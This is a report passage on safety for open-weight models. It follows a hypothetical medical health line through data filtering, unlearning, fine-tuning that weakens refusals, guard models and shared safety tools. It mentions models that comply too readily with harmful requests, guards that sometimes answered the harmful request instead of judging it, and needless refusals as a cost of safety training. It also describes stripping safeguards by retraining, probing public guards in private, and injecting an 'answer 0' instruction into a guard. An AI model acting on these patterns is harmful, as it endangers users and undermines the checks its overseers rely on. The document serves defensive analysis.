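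Training data was again among the weakest areas, and the health line could use information about it. If the health line knew that the model had learned little about newborns, it could send all calls about newborns to the nurse. Otherwise, it has to discover the weakness from the model's answers. Tan and colleagues add that outsiders who lack the training data and methods can't check a developer's safety claims.

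Information about models gets worse further down the supply chain. The transparency ranking does not cover the independent developers who adapt models and upload the results. If the health line picks a stranger's compressed, medically retrained copy of Qwen, Alibaba's test results are for a different model. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers publish official test results for compressed versions, and that hubs display which tests exist for each model. Users now work out much of this by trial and error.

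### Developers that publish few safety tests

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. It gave an F to Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which all release open-weight models that many others build on. For DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the institute found no published tests of dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking or autonomous AI research.

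Z.ai did publish one relevant score, GLM-5's 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 on the test's 1,507 tasks to help judge whether the model was dangerous. Z.ai's report presents the score as a measure of ability and does not assess the risk.

An F here means that the experts saw little evidence of testing. The company may have done little, or it may have published little. The institute admits that it often can't tell which, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer its survey. Chinese rules also require security assessments before some public launches, so companies there may do work that they show to regulators but not to the public. But the institute found no binding national rules in China that specifically cover the most extreme risks. Another weakness of the overall scores is that one of the 37 indicators is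 whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

Alibaba did better on everyday behavior. It got a C− for current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents, while Meta got a D− and xAI an F. Reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark performance was stronger than expected, and Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse. This makes Qwen a more reasonable choice for the health line than Alibaba's F would suggest, because the missing tests mostly concern weapons and hacking, which would harm people other than the line's callers.

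Tan and colleagues argue that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers and poorly funded groups can't reliably pay for years of testing and monitoring. That explanation fits a struggling academic project better than it fits Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Keeping a model closed doesn't make its developer careful either, as xAI's grades suggest. OpenAI did extra testing before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss model. It retrained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate what someone might achieve by adapting it maliciously. It skipped this step for GPT-5.5 because it doesn't release that model's weights.

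Even the leading developers leave important safety work undone. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although Google's documents cite early results from an outside group's laboratory trial. OpenAI's outside testers finished evaluating GPT-5.5 only after many OpenAI teams had begun using it. No company got an overall grade above C+. A small adopter that copied the best of them would still have these gaps.

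### What the health line knows better

A laboratory tests a model for millions of possible uses and can't know much about any one of them. The health line's staff know that most callers are worried parents, who give a child's weight without saying whether it is in pounds or kilograms, and that some whisper because the child is asleep. Spelda and Stritecky note that red-teaming depends heavily on the field and setting, and that the people whose preferences shape a model's training represent only some social groups. A nurse who has taken such calls for ten years might find failures in a morning that a professional red team wouldn't think to look for.

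Many failures also involve no fault in the model. Speech recognition may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", or the software may drop the child's age before the question reaches the model. The model may also correctly refer a night-time emergency to the nurse's desk, but nobody responds because the nurse went home at six.

Changes around the model can also make up for its mistakes. Suppose the model misses 5% of emergencies, and the company adds a rule that sends every call about chest pain, breathing trouble or a very young baby straight to the nurse. The rule alone would catch 80% of emergencies. If the model and the rule fail independently, both miss only 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, of emergencies. Achieving this by improving the model alone would mean cutting its errors by four-fifths. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both could easily miss an unusual emergency. The nurse would also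 have to take more calls.

One of the Future of Life Institute's experts objected that laboratories' focus on the inside of a model ignores the conditions in which people use it. Another argued that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, involve models that comply too readily with their users. Despite good benchmark scores, developers have also faced lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm. Laboratories are adjusting to these problems. OpenAI now tests how its models handle mental health in conversations that change with each answer, because some problems appear only after a long exchange, but the users in these tests are still simulated.

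The argument for looking at the whole system works well for a company that wants to protect its users, but not for weapons and hacking, where the person running the system may intend the harm and leave out any filter. There, the upstream developer's choices before release matter far more than anything a downstream adopter like the health line does.

It would help to know how often ordinary accidents are caused by the model and how often by the software, instructions or staffing around it, but neither the indices nor the r/LocalLLaMA study measures this. A company can at least investigate its own cases. When the health line reviews a wrong dose, it can give the same question to the original Qwen model, its fine-tuned version and the complete system. If only the complete system gets it wrong, the company can probably fix the fault itself. If the original model also gets it wrong, every other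 company that uses Qwen for medical advice may have the same problem.

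## Safeguards built into the released weights

Safeguards inside the weights come closer to a public good than any other kind. When the health line downloads Qwen, it also gets whatever safety work Alibaba did on the weights, with nothing extra to install or pay for. The next company to download the file gets the same protection. A filter or guard model protects callers only if the adopter runs it, and someone who wants to misuse the model can leave it out.

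Adopters can't decline safeguards built into the weights, though. If Alibaba removed all knowledge of poisons to hinder poisoners, the health line would lose information it needs when parents call about toddlers who have eaten berries. The safeguards may also weaken when anyone changes the weights, as the health line does when it fine-tunes the model.

| Stage | What goes in | What changes in the model | Main cost | How long it lasts |
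|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Training text without the dangerous material | It never learns the material | Under 1% of training computation, plus some harmless text | Longest in most tests, but researchers dispute this |
| Safety training | Model answers and people's rankings | It refuses more often | Needless refusals | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Simulated attempts to undo the safeguards | Harmful retraining takes longer | More computation, sometimes worse general ability | A few hundred training steps at best in independent tests |
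| Removing knowledge | Text on the dangerous subject, plus ordinary text | It loses access to the knowledge, or the part that holds it | Weaker results in neighboring subjects | Ordinary fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back |

### Filtering the training data

One safeguard is to leave dangerous information out of a model's training data, so that the model can't easily reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all their data and others on data without text about biological threats. Their filter first searched for specialist terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the collection. A small language model could then classify the rest, using about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers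 skipped this second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the total.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance in one format, but kept their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. More importantly for adopters, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

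Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, so a useful article with one unwanted passage could mostly stay. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one 30th. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the health line's Qwen is fifteen times larger than the largest model they tested.

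Researchers now disagree about how long the effect lasts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse in short training runs on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. The 10,000-step figure is therefore not a guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues had cautioned that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They put more hope in the scarcity of good data, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make.

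Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Removing toxic text from the training data doesn't reliably make it harder to get toxic output from a model, and sometimes makes it easier. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. The evidence is mixed even for facts. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics.

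Filtering takes little computation, but removing the text may make the model less capable. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier had a precision of 44%, so most of what it flagged was harmless. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters for quality, not safety, and found that large models with enough computation do best with no filter. If that carries over to safety filters, the largest developers may lose more by filtering than standard tests show. They also have to choose the filter before training, when they don't yet know how capable the model will be, and correcting a bad choice can mean retraining from scratch.

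*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data curation as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after modification. Developers have adopted it unevenly. Casper and colleagues found that, among the most downloaded 2025 models from each of ten organizations, six of the ten mentioned choosing data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

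### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Safety training comes after the model has learned most of what it knows. It makes the model less likely to use some of that knowledge, but mostly leaves the knowledge in place. Because the same weights produce both refusals and the model's other behavior, later training can weaken refusals by accident.

The health line's few thousand training examples are all helpful answers, so each training step makes such answers more likely, and no example reinforces refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Screening the examples for harmful content doesn't help, because they contain none. The subject needn't be sensitive either. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows two 7-billion-weight models complying with harmful requests more often after training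 on school mathematics, the sentiment of short texts, or code.

Training models for medical use has weakened their safeguards slightly in some cases and severely in others. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, to 15 models. Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical version, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, while another medical version did so for only 4.8%.

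If the health line took 100 calls a day and one in 500 involved a question this dangerous, it would get 73 such calls a year. A model that fails 1.6% of the time would give about one unsafe answer a year, one that fails 4.8% of the time would give three or four, and one that fails 61.2% of the time would give about 45.

The same study suggests that choosing a safe starting model may not be enough. The general models from the Llama and Qwen families gave unsafe answers 1.6% and 20.7% of the time, while medical models from those families, both in the Aloe series, did so 23.9% and 22.6% of the time. The adopter's training may therefore matter more than the developer's, although this isn't a controlled comparison because different teams made the models in different ways.

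*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical conversations, compares models more directly. Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50, and the drop was larger for the 32-billion-weight version. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), an UltraMedical model was safer than its general-purpose counterpart, while three other medical models were less safe. The health line can't assume that a model that does well on one kind of dangerous request will do well on another.

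Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found milder effects. He trained three small models, of 1 to 2.6 billion weights, on healthcare, legal and financial data. In the models that already had safety training, the success rate of harmful requests rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 10.3 points, in a model trained on healthcare data. One independent researcher's results on such small models don't settle what happens to Qwen, but they show that a collapse isn't inevitable.

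Adopters can try to preserve the refusals or restore them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a training method that protects the parts of the model's internal activity that matter for refusing. The method kept refusal rates around 95% after training on general instructions. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a method that starts from a written safety policy, which a nurse could help write. It improved the medical safety of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model at low cost and left most of the model's medical ability intact. However, none of the three remedies that Paramkusham tried made the safety-trained models refuse more harmful requests. Mixing safety examples into the training data raised the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 9.6 points.

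So the health line has to test the model again after every round of training, and even the test can give a wrong result. Paramkusham's scoring program looked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and at first missed those with a curly apostrophe, which made one model look several times less safe than it was.

Upstream developers can publish better training recipes, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) observes that fixes to open models work only where adopters install them. Every adopter receives the original safety training with the weights, but each has to work to keep it intact.

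### Training that resists tampering

Some developers of safeguards try to prepare the model for later changes. In one approach, they repeatedly simulate an attempt to retrain the model for harm, then adjust the weights to make the attempt less effective. They aim to make harmful retraining slow and expensive without hindering useful fine-tuning. If this worked well, the health line could train the model on its callers' questions and keep the refusals Alibaba built into it.

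Methods for making safeguards hard to remove don't work well so far. Their inventors often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of training steps or more, but Casper and colleagues put the best result in tests by other researchers at several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models under many kinds of modification, also found current defenses largely unsuccessful. Someone with the weights and some skill can generally remove the safeguards.

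The gap between the inventors' results and everyone else's is a good argument for outside testing, but developers do little of it before release. Casper and colleagues examined ten popular models and found no mention of tamper-resistant training in any of the releases. Only gpt-oss came with results on malicious retraining. Developers may do more than they publish, but they have little commercial reason to pay for a safeguard that only slows a determined person down and that most customers would never notice.

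### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model after training it, which researchers call unlearning. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model on two sets of text. It pushes the model's internal activity on text about the dangerous subject toward a random pattern, so that the model can no longer respond coherently on that subject, while keeping its activity on ordinary text close to what it was before.

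Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B, and its score on the WMDP-Bio questions fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would give 25%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. The fine-tuning hadn't retaught the model biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

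Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, moves the knowledge into parts of the model that they can delete. Qwen3.5-35B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added eight experts to each layer. During training, text on dangerous biology changed only the new experts, and ordinary text changed only the old ones, while the router learned to send each kind of text to the matching experts. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model. The score fell to 32.4%, and rose to only 42.8% after the same general fine-tuning.

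Unfortunately, this doesn't show what the health line's own fine-tuning would do. Jin and colleagues restored the extra experts before fine-tuning so that they could absorb any dangerous knowledge, then deleted them again. A developer can do this before release, but an adopter gets a model without those experts. The result was also weaker on another model, Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

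Shilov and colleagues reserve a removable part of the model from the start of training. In their test with a model of 254 million weights, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology after they erased that part, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. A strict data filter did equally well, but it also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science from the training data. Reserving part of the model made training on everything else about 6% less efficient.

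Both methods leave the developer with a complete model and a reduced one. The developer can release the reduced model to everybody and let vetted researchers use the complete one, so the safer model is a public good and the more knowledgeable one is a club good.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt, and knowledge people need

A model can use information in its prompt even if it didn't learn that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave each question, with the relevant summary, to their models trained on filtered data. The models answered well despite having learned little about the subject in training. Circuit breaking, a form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, prevented this, but no combination of defenses the researchers tried withstood a determined effort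 to get around it.

Casper and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, and it becomes more important as models search the web on their own. They also note that nobody has properly measured how much worse a model performs on a complicated task when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Human experts search better than novices because they know what to look for and which results to distrust, and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still protect against the most difficult misuse, even if it did little to stop a model from repeating a fact from a paper. Someone who already has the paper may not need a model to repeat it.

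The health line can usefully put its approved dose tables in the prompt instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But a model needs some grasp of a subject to use a reference, so dose tables would not make a model that lacks medical knowledge fit to answer a parent. The models from which Rathi and Radford had removed medical knowledge scored near chance on medical exams and almost always misused medical terms that appeared in a question. One model's output described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

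Nobody proposes removing all of medicine from a public model, as that experiment did, but narrower removal still affects neighboring subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions in a general knowledge test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost points. A small laboratory studying vaccines would notice this more than most users, and it would struggle to repair the damage because of the same scarcity of good training data that hinders would-be attackers.

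Filtering may be easier in biology than in computer security. Most people never need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, so a careful filter can remove a good deal of it before many of them notice. In computer security, defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, because they have to understand how a break-in works to find the weakness or trace the intruder. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can remove what attackers need while keeping what defenders need. Removal can also affect seemingly unrelated skills. When Jin and colleagues removed hacking knowledge from Google's Gemma 4, its score on school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

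If Z.ai had removed GLM-5.2's knowledge of hacking before release, the model might not have been able to help Hugging Face's staff analyze the July 2026 break-in. Z.ai could have kept a complete version for trusted defenders, but Hugging Face would have needed approval before the attack.

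## Shared safety tools and tests

Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that Alibaba built into Qwen, but the health line can also put checks around the model. It doesn't have to write these checks itself, because companies, governments and nonprofits give away many of the tools.

| Kind of tool | Example | What it can do for the health line | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | gpt-oss-safeguard | Check callers' questions and the system's answers | Write a policy and decide what happens after a flag |
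| Rule-based guardrail | NeMo Guardrails | Send every mention of chest pain to the nurse | List the words that callers really use |
| Vulnerability scanner | garak | Try known attacks and report which ones work | Fix the weaknesses |
| Evaluation framework | Inspect | Run a set of test questions and score the answers | Supply the questions and the right answers |
| Benchmark | AILuminate | Compare models before choosing one | Judge whether the test resembles its calls |
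| Safe file format | Safetensors | Load weights without running hidden code | Avoid files in riskier formats |

A safe file format takes the least effort to adopt. Files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened, so a poisoned model could take over the health line's server before it answers any calls. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores weights without executable code. A hub can also scan files for all its users. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a commercial scanner connected to Hugging Face has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models.

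Other tools test the finished system by attacking it. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists several free ones, including the company's own garak, which checks whether a model leaks data or can be prompted to ignore its instructions. Microsoft's PyRIT automates similar attacks, and Microsoft's Assert turns plain-language requirements into tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. Each test consists of a set of questions, a procedure for getting the model's answers and a method of scoring them. The health line could use Inspect to run 3,000 dose questions overnight, but the nurse would still have to supply the correct doses for scoring.

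MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains AILuminate, a benchmark that covers hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and bad specialist advice. It publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps others secret for official scoring. The scores would help the health line rule out reckless models, but would be little help in judging a model's advice on doses for newborns.

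### How a guard model applies a written policy

Many guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, come with a fixed list of what counts as unsafe. This is convenient for catching requests for weapons, but such a list is unlikely to cover the advice a nurse worries about most. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model from October 2025, instead reads a policy that the adopter writes. On the health line it could work like this:

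1. The nurse writes the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rules, and examples near the boundary. The nurse might define a young baby as one under three months old, and forbid any reply that tells the parent of a young baby with a fever to wait.
2. The company's software sends the guard the policy and the text to check. In this case a parent has reported that a ten-week-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C, and Qwen has drafted a reply that recommends fluids and a good night's sleep.
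3. The guard writes out its reasoning, comparing the baby's age, the fever and the advice with the policy.
4. It then gives a label, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The company can also ask for the number of the broken rule and a short explanation.
5. The company's software acts on the label, for example by holding back the reply and putting the call through to the nurse. The guard can't do this itself. Developers decide "how, if at all" to use its conclusions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

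If the guard keeps flagging harmless calls about teething, the nurse can change the policy, and the change applies from the next call. An older type of guard, called a classifier, learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It doesn't use the policy, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate than a guard that reads the policy, but the health line has far fewer examples.

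The policy has to be short. Early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (about a page) works best, and that each additional policy makes the guard slightly less accurate. The nurse therefore can't paste in her whole handbook.

A guard also needs hardware and time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* states that the larger version fits on one H100, an expensive data-center processor, and the smaller on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. In some launches, OpenAI devotes up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. To save time, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the slower model should check, and sometimes lets the answer through while the check is still running. Letting answers through early would be risky on the health line, because a parent may hear the wrong dose and hang up before the check finishes.

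### What happens with a million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guard detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The guard catches 900 harmful requests and misses 100, but only 900 of its 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces a lot of false alarms.

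If five people reviewed flags for eight hours a day, they would have 13 seconds for each. At a minute per flag, the company would need 23 full-time reviewers. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for even half of the flags to be correct.

The company could block every flagged request automatically, but then it would turn away 9,990 harmless users a day. On a medical service, these might include some of the people who most need help, such as a parent whose child has swallowed a bottle of pills and who asks much the same question as someone planning a poisoning.

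A second guard could check only what the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 810 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones would still be flagged. About 89% of the flags would then be right, and the five people could each review their share in three hours. However, the two guards together would miss 190 harmful requests, up from 100 with one guard. Real guards tend to misclassify the same oddly worded requests, so the second one would probably remove fewer false alarms than this.

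The health line is much better off because it gets only 100 calls a day. At the same rates, it would have about one false alarm a day and one harmful call every ten days. Only 8% of its flags would be right, but a nurse could easily review them all. Flags become hard to review when a tiny staff serves an enormous number of users, and free open models make it easy to end up in that position.

### How well open guards perform

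Researchers often score guards with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This can make a guard look much better than it will be in use. The guard in the example above has an F1 of 94% on a test where half of the questions are harmful, but only 15% on the service with a million requests. An adopter needs to know the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which F1 on a balanced test doesn't measure.

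In one of OpenAI's own tests, the guard models it has released were modestly less accurate than its internal tool. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two released models labeled 46.3% and 43.6% of texts correctly, compared with 52.2% for the internal tool. The test was hard because a text counted only if the model labeled it correctly under several policies at once. On an older set of moderation examples, the released models did as well as the internal tool.

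Guards do worse on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, judged 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones. The accuracy of one of IBM's Granite guards fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Two of the guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of judging it.

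Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but many of the new prompts also disguised the request as business or research, so they may have been harder. There were only 145 new prompts, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. The general warning is still sound, and an attacker who downloads a public guard can test prompts against it in private until one gets through.

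The guard can also be attacked, because it reads whatever strangers type. A caller could include a sentence telling it to answer 0. OpenAI ran a related test in which a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller guard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model it was made from. The test used ordinary conversation rather than classification, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work on the health line.

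### Guards in other languages

Some guards now officially support 17 or 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that much of their training data is machine-translated English safety data. *SingGuard* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 58% of the harmful prompts in one multilingual test set and 29% in another. About 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, so its main problem was missing harmful prompts.

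Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested eight guards in ten African languages. They started with difficult questions from health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six countries. AI models used the questions to write local safety policies, and conversations that followed or broke those policies. Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The table gives F1 scores for five of the guards.

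| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which apply their own fixed rules. Some of the drop may come from bad translation. The researchers discarded the worst translations, but native speakers checked samples in only four languages. Still, the results suggest that a company using gpt-oss-safeguard should keep its policy in English, even if its callers speak Swahili or Yoruba. The larger version did worse than the smaller one in every column, so paying for the bigger processor would not have helped.

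Several general-purpose open models did as well as the specialized guards when given the same policies. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had the highest score of all, 87.6, when the conversations were in African languages and the policies were in English. A small company might therefore be able to use a general-purpose model it already runs instead of a specialized guard.

Training a guard for particular languages can narrow the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard for English and ten Indian languages. When checking users' messages, the guard had an F1 of 89% in English and an average of 88% in the other languages. But somebody has to do this work for each group of languages. Neither study covers Wolof, so a health line in Senegal would have to test a guard itself.

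### How many adopters use them

Data on how many companies run a guard model around an open model are scarce. The closest figures come from Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey about AI security in general. Only 23% of organizations said they enforced their rules when an AI system acts, which is when a guard would operate. 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and 11% had nothing in place.

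The survey was published with the security company Netskope, which sells such protection and benefits if the figures look bad. It also covers organizations that use closed models, whose developers usually run filters for them. The share of open-model adopters with a working guard could be higher or lower than 23%. Download counts wouldn't show the actual share, because a company can download a guard and never turn it on.

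### Who maintains the tools

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a nonprofit that builds and maintains free safety software. Surman and Bdeir write in *ROOST* that it grew out of Columbia University research that Mozilla helped fund, and that it launched during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The nonprofit helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard and write its guide, and it runs a forum where users of open safety models compare results.

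ROOST's Osprey applies simple rules to each event and can call a guard model only when the rules can't settle the case, which saves computing power. On the health line, a rule could send a call about chest pain straight to the nurse, while the guard model checked vaguer complaints. Osprey also records which rule called the guard model and the explanation the guard model gave for its verdict, so staff can study the record after a mistake.

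The same circle of people met in San Francisco in November 2024 and set out what was missing. Mozilla and Columbia held the meeting, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, and more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts took part. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the resulting program, which has five priorities: involve affected communities, make content filters that keep up with new uses, build safety infrastructure for the whole ecosystem, develop safeguards for AI agents, and broaden the lists of harms that developers consider. It also reports that few safety benchmarks exist for images, sound or languages other than English.

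The biggest recent effort is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026 to share open tools for securing software and AI agents. Its launch list had 37 organizations, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, and membership passed 120 within about a week. Contributions include NOOA, NVIDIA's framework for testing agents; HPE's work on verifying the identity of agents; and Shieldstral, a guard model from the French developer Mistral. Hugging Face offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation.

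*Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), a review by the software company noze, points out that most of the alliance's first contributions already existed. Noze supports the alliance's aims and sells a related product, but its review is fairly critical. When the alliance launched, the review found no detailed governance structure, joint roadmap, named leaders or product developed jointly by members.

The alliance has since dealt with part of this. In early September, it moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, expects companies to contribute more readily now that NVIDIA no longer appears to control it. But that month, the alliance's site offered a way to join and one proposal for comment, on sharing incident reports (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the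 open*). It didn't name a board or publish a charter, so adopters of the tools still can't tell who decides which faults to fix first.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at launch, and noze found no public explanation from any of them. The longer list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also omits all three, along with Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai's absence is a bit awkward because the alliance's case for open models relies on the July break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Without the Chinese developers, the alliance also lacks the people who know most about many of the models its tools are meant to protect.

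The absent American laboratories have supported joint security work before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all backed the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which began in July 2024 under the standards body OASIS Open. Its *CoSAI Charter* (2024) described a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines for developers. Two years later there was another alliance with some of the same members, including NVIDIA and Microsoft. Both alliances may do useful work, but a five-person company now has to look for advice in more places.

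Much of the new alliance's work also concerns security rather than everyday safety. Verifying an agent's identity can stop an intruder from posing as the health line's software, but the real software could still give the wrong dose.

### The work that remains after downloading a tool

Free tools spare organizations the cost of developing a safeguard. For a guard model, that cost is far more than the health line could afford. Organizations still have to pay to connect the safeguard, keep it up to date and find out whether it works.

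François and colleagues found that many tools duplicate each other or don't work together, which makes them more expensive to deploy. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't work properly without a particular message format. Mozilla's developers have written free software that puts different guards behind a common interface, which should make it easier to replace one with another. An engineer still has to connect the guard to the telephone system, decide what the caller hears during a delay, and choose what happens if the guard crashes.

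After that, someone has to watch for faults in the tools. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) counted 295 security advisories on GitHub that mentioned language-model components between January 2025 and January 2026, or more than 20 a month. Most wouldn't affect any one company, but someone has to read enough of them to find the ones that do. Volunteers may also stop maintaining a tool. Akrites, a Linux Foundation project from June 2026, offers to take over critical software packages that have lost their maintainers, which could save adopters from replacing them in a hurry.

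Finding out whether its guard works is harder for a small company. With 100 harmful test calls, the health line could estimate a detection rate of around 90% to within about six percentage points. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, the health line would need almost three years to collect that many. The nurse can invent examples, but she may not think of the wording that real callers use. An AI model could help her mark the results, although *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that automated judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

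ROOST offers hands-on help from technical experts, which may be more useful to the health line than another free program. But those experts can help only a limited number of companies.

A company can get a good deal of protection from shared safety tools if it has one capable engineer and a nurse with time to write a policy, but a company with neither probably won't install them.

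## Sharing reports of incidents and flaws

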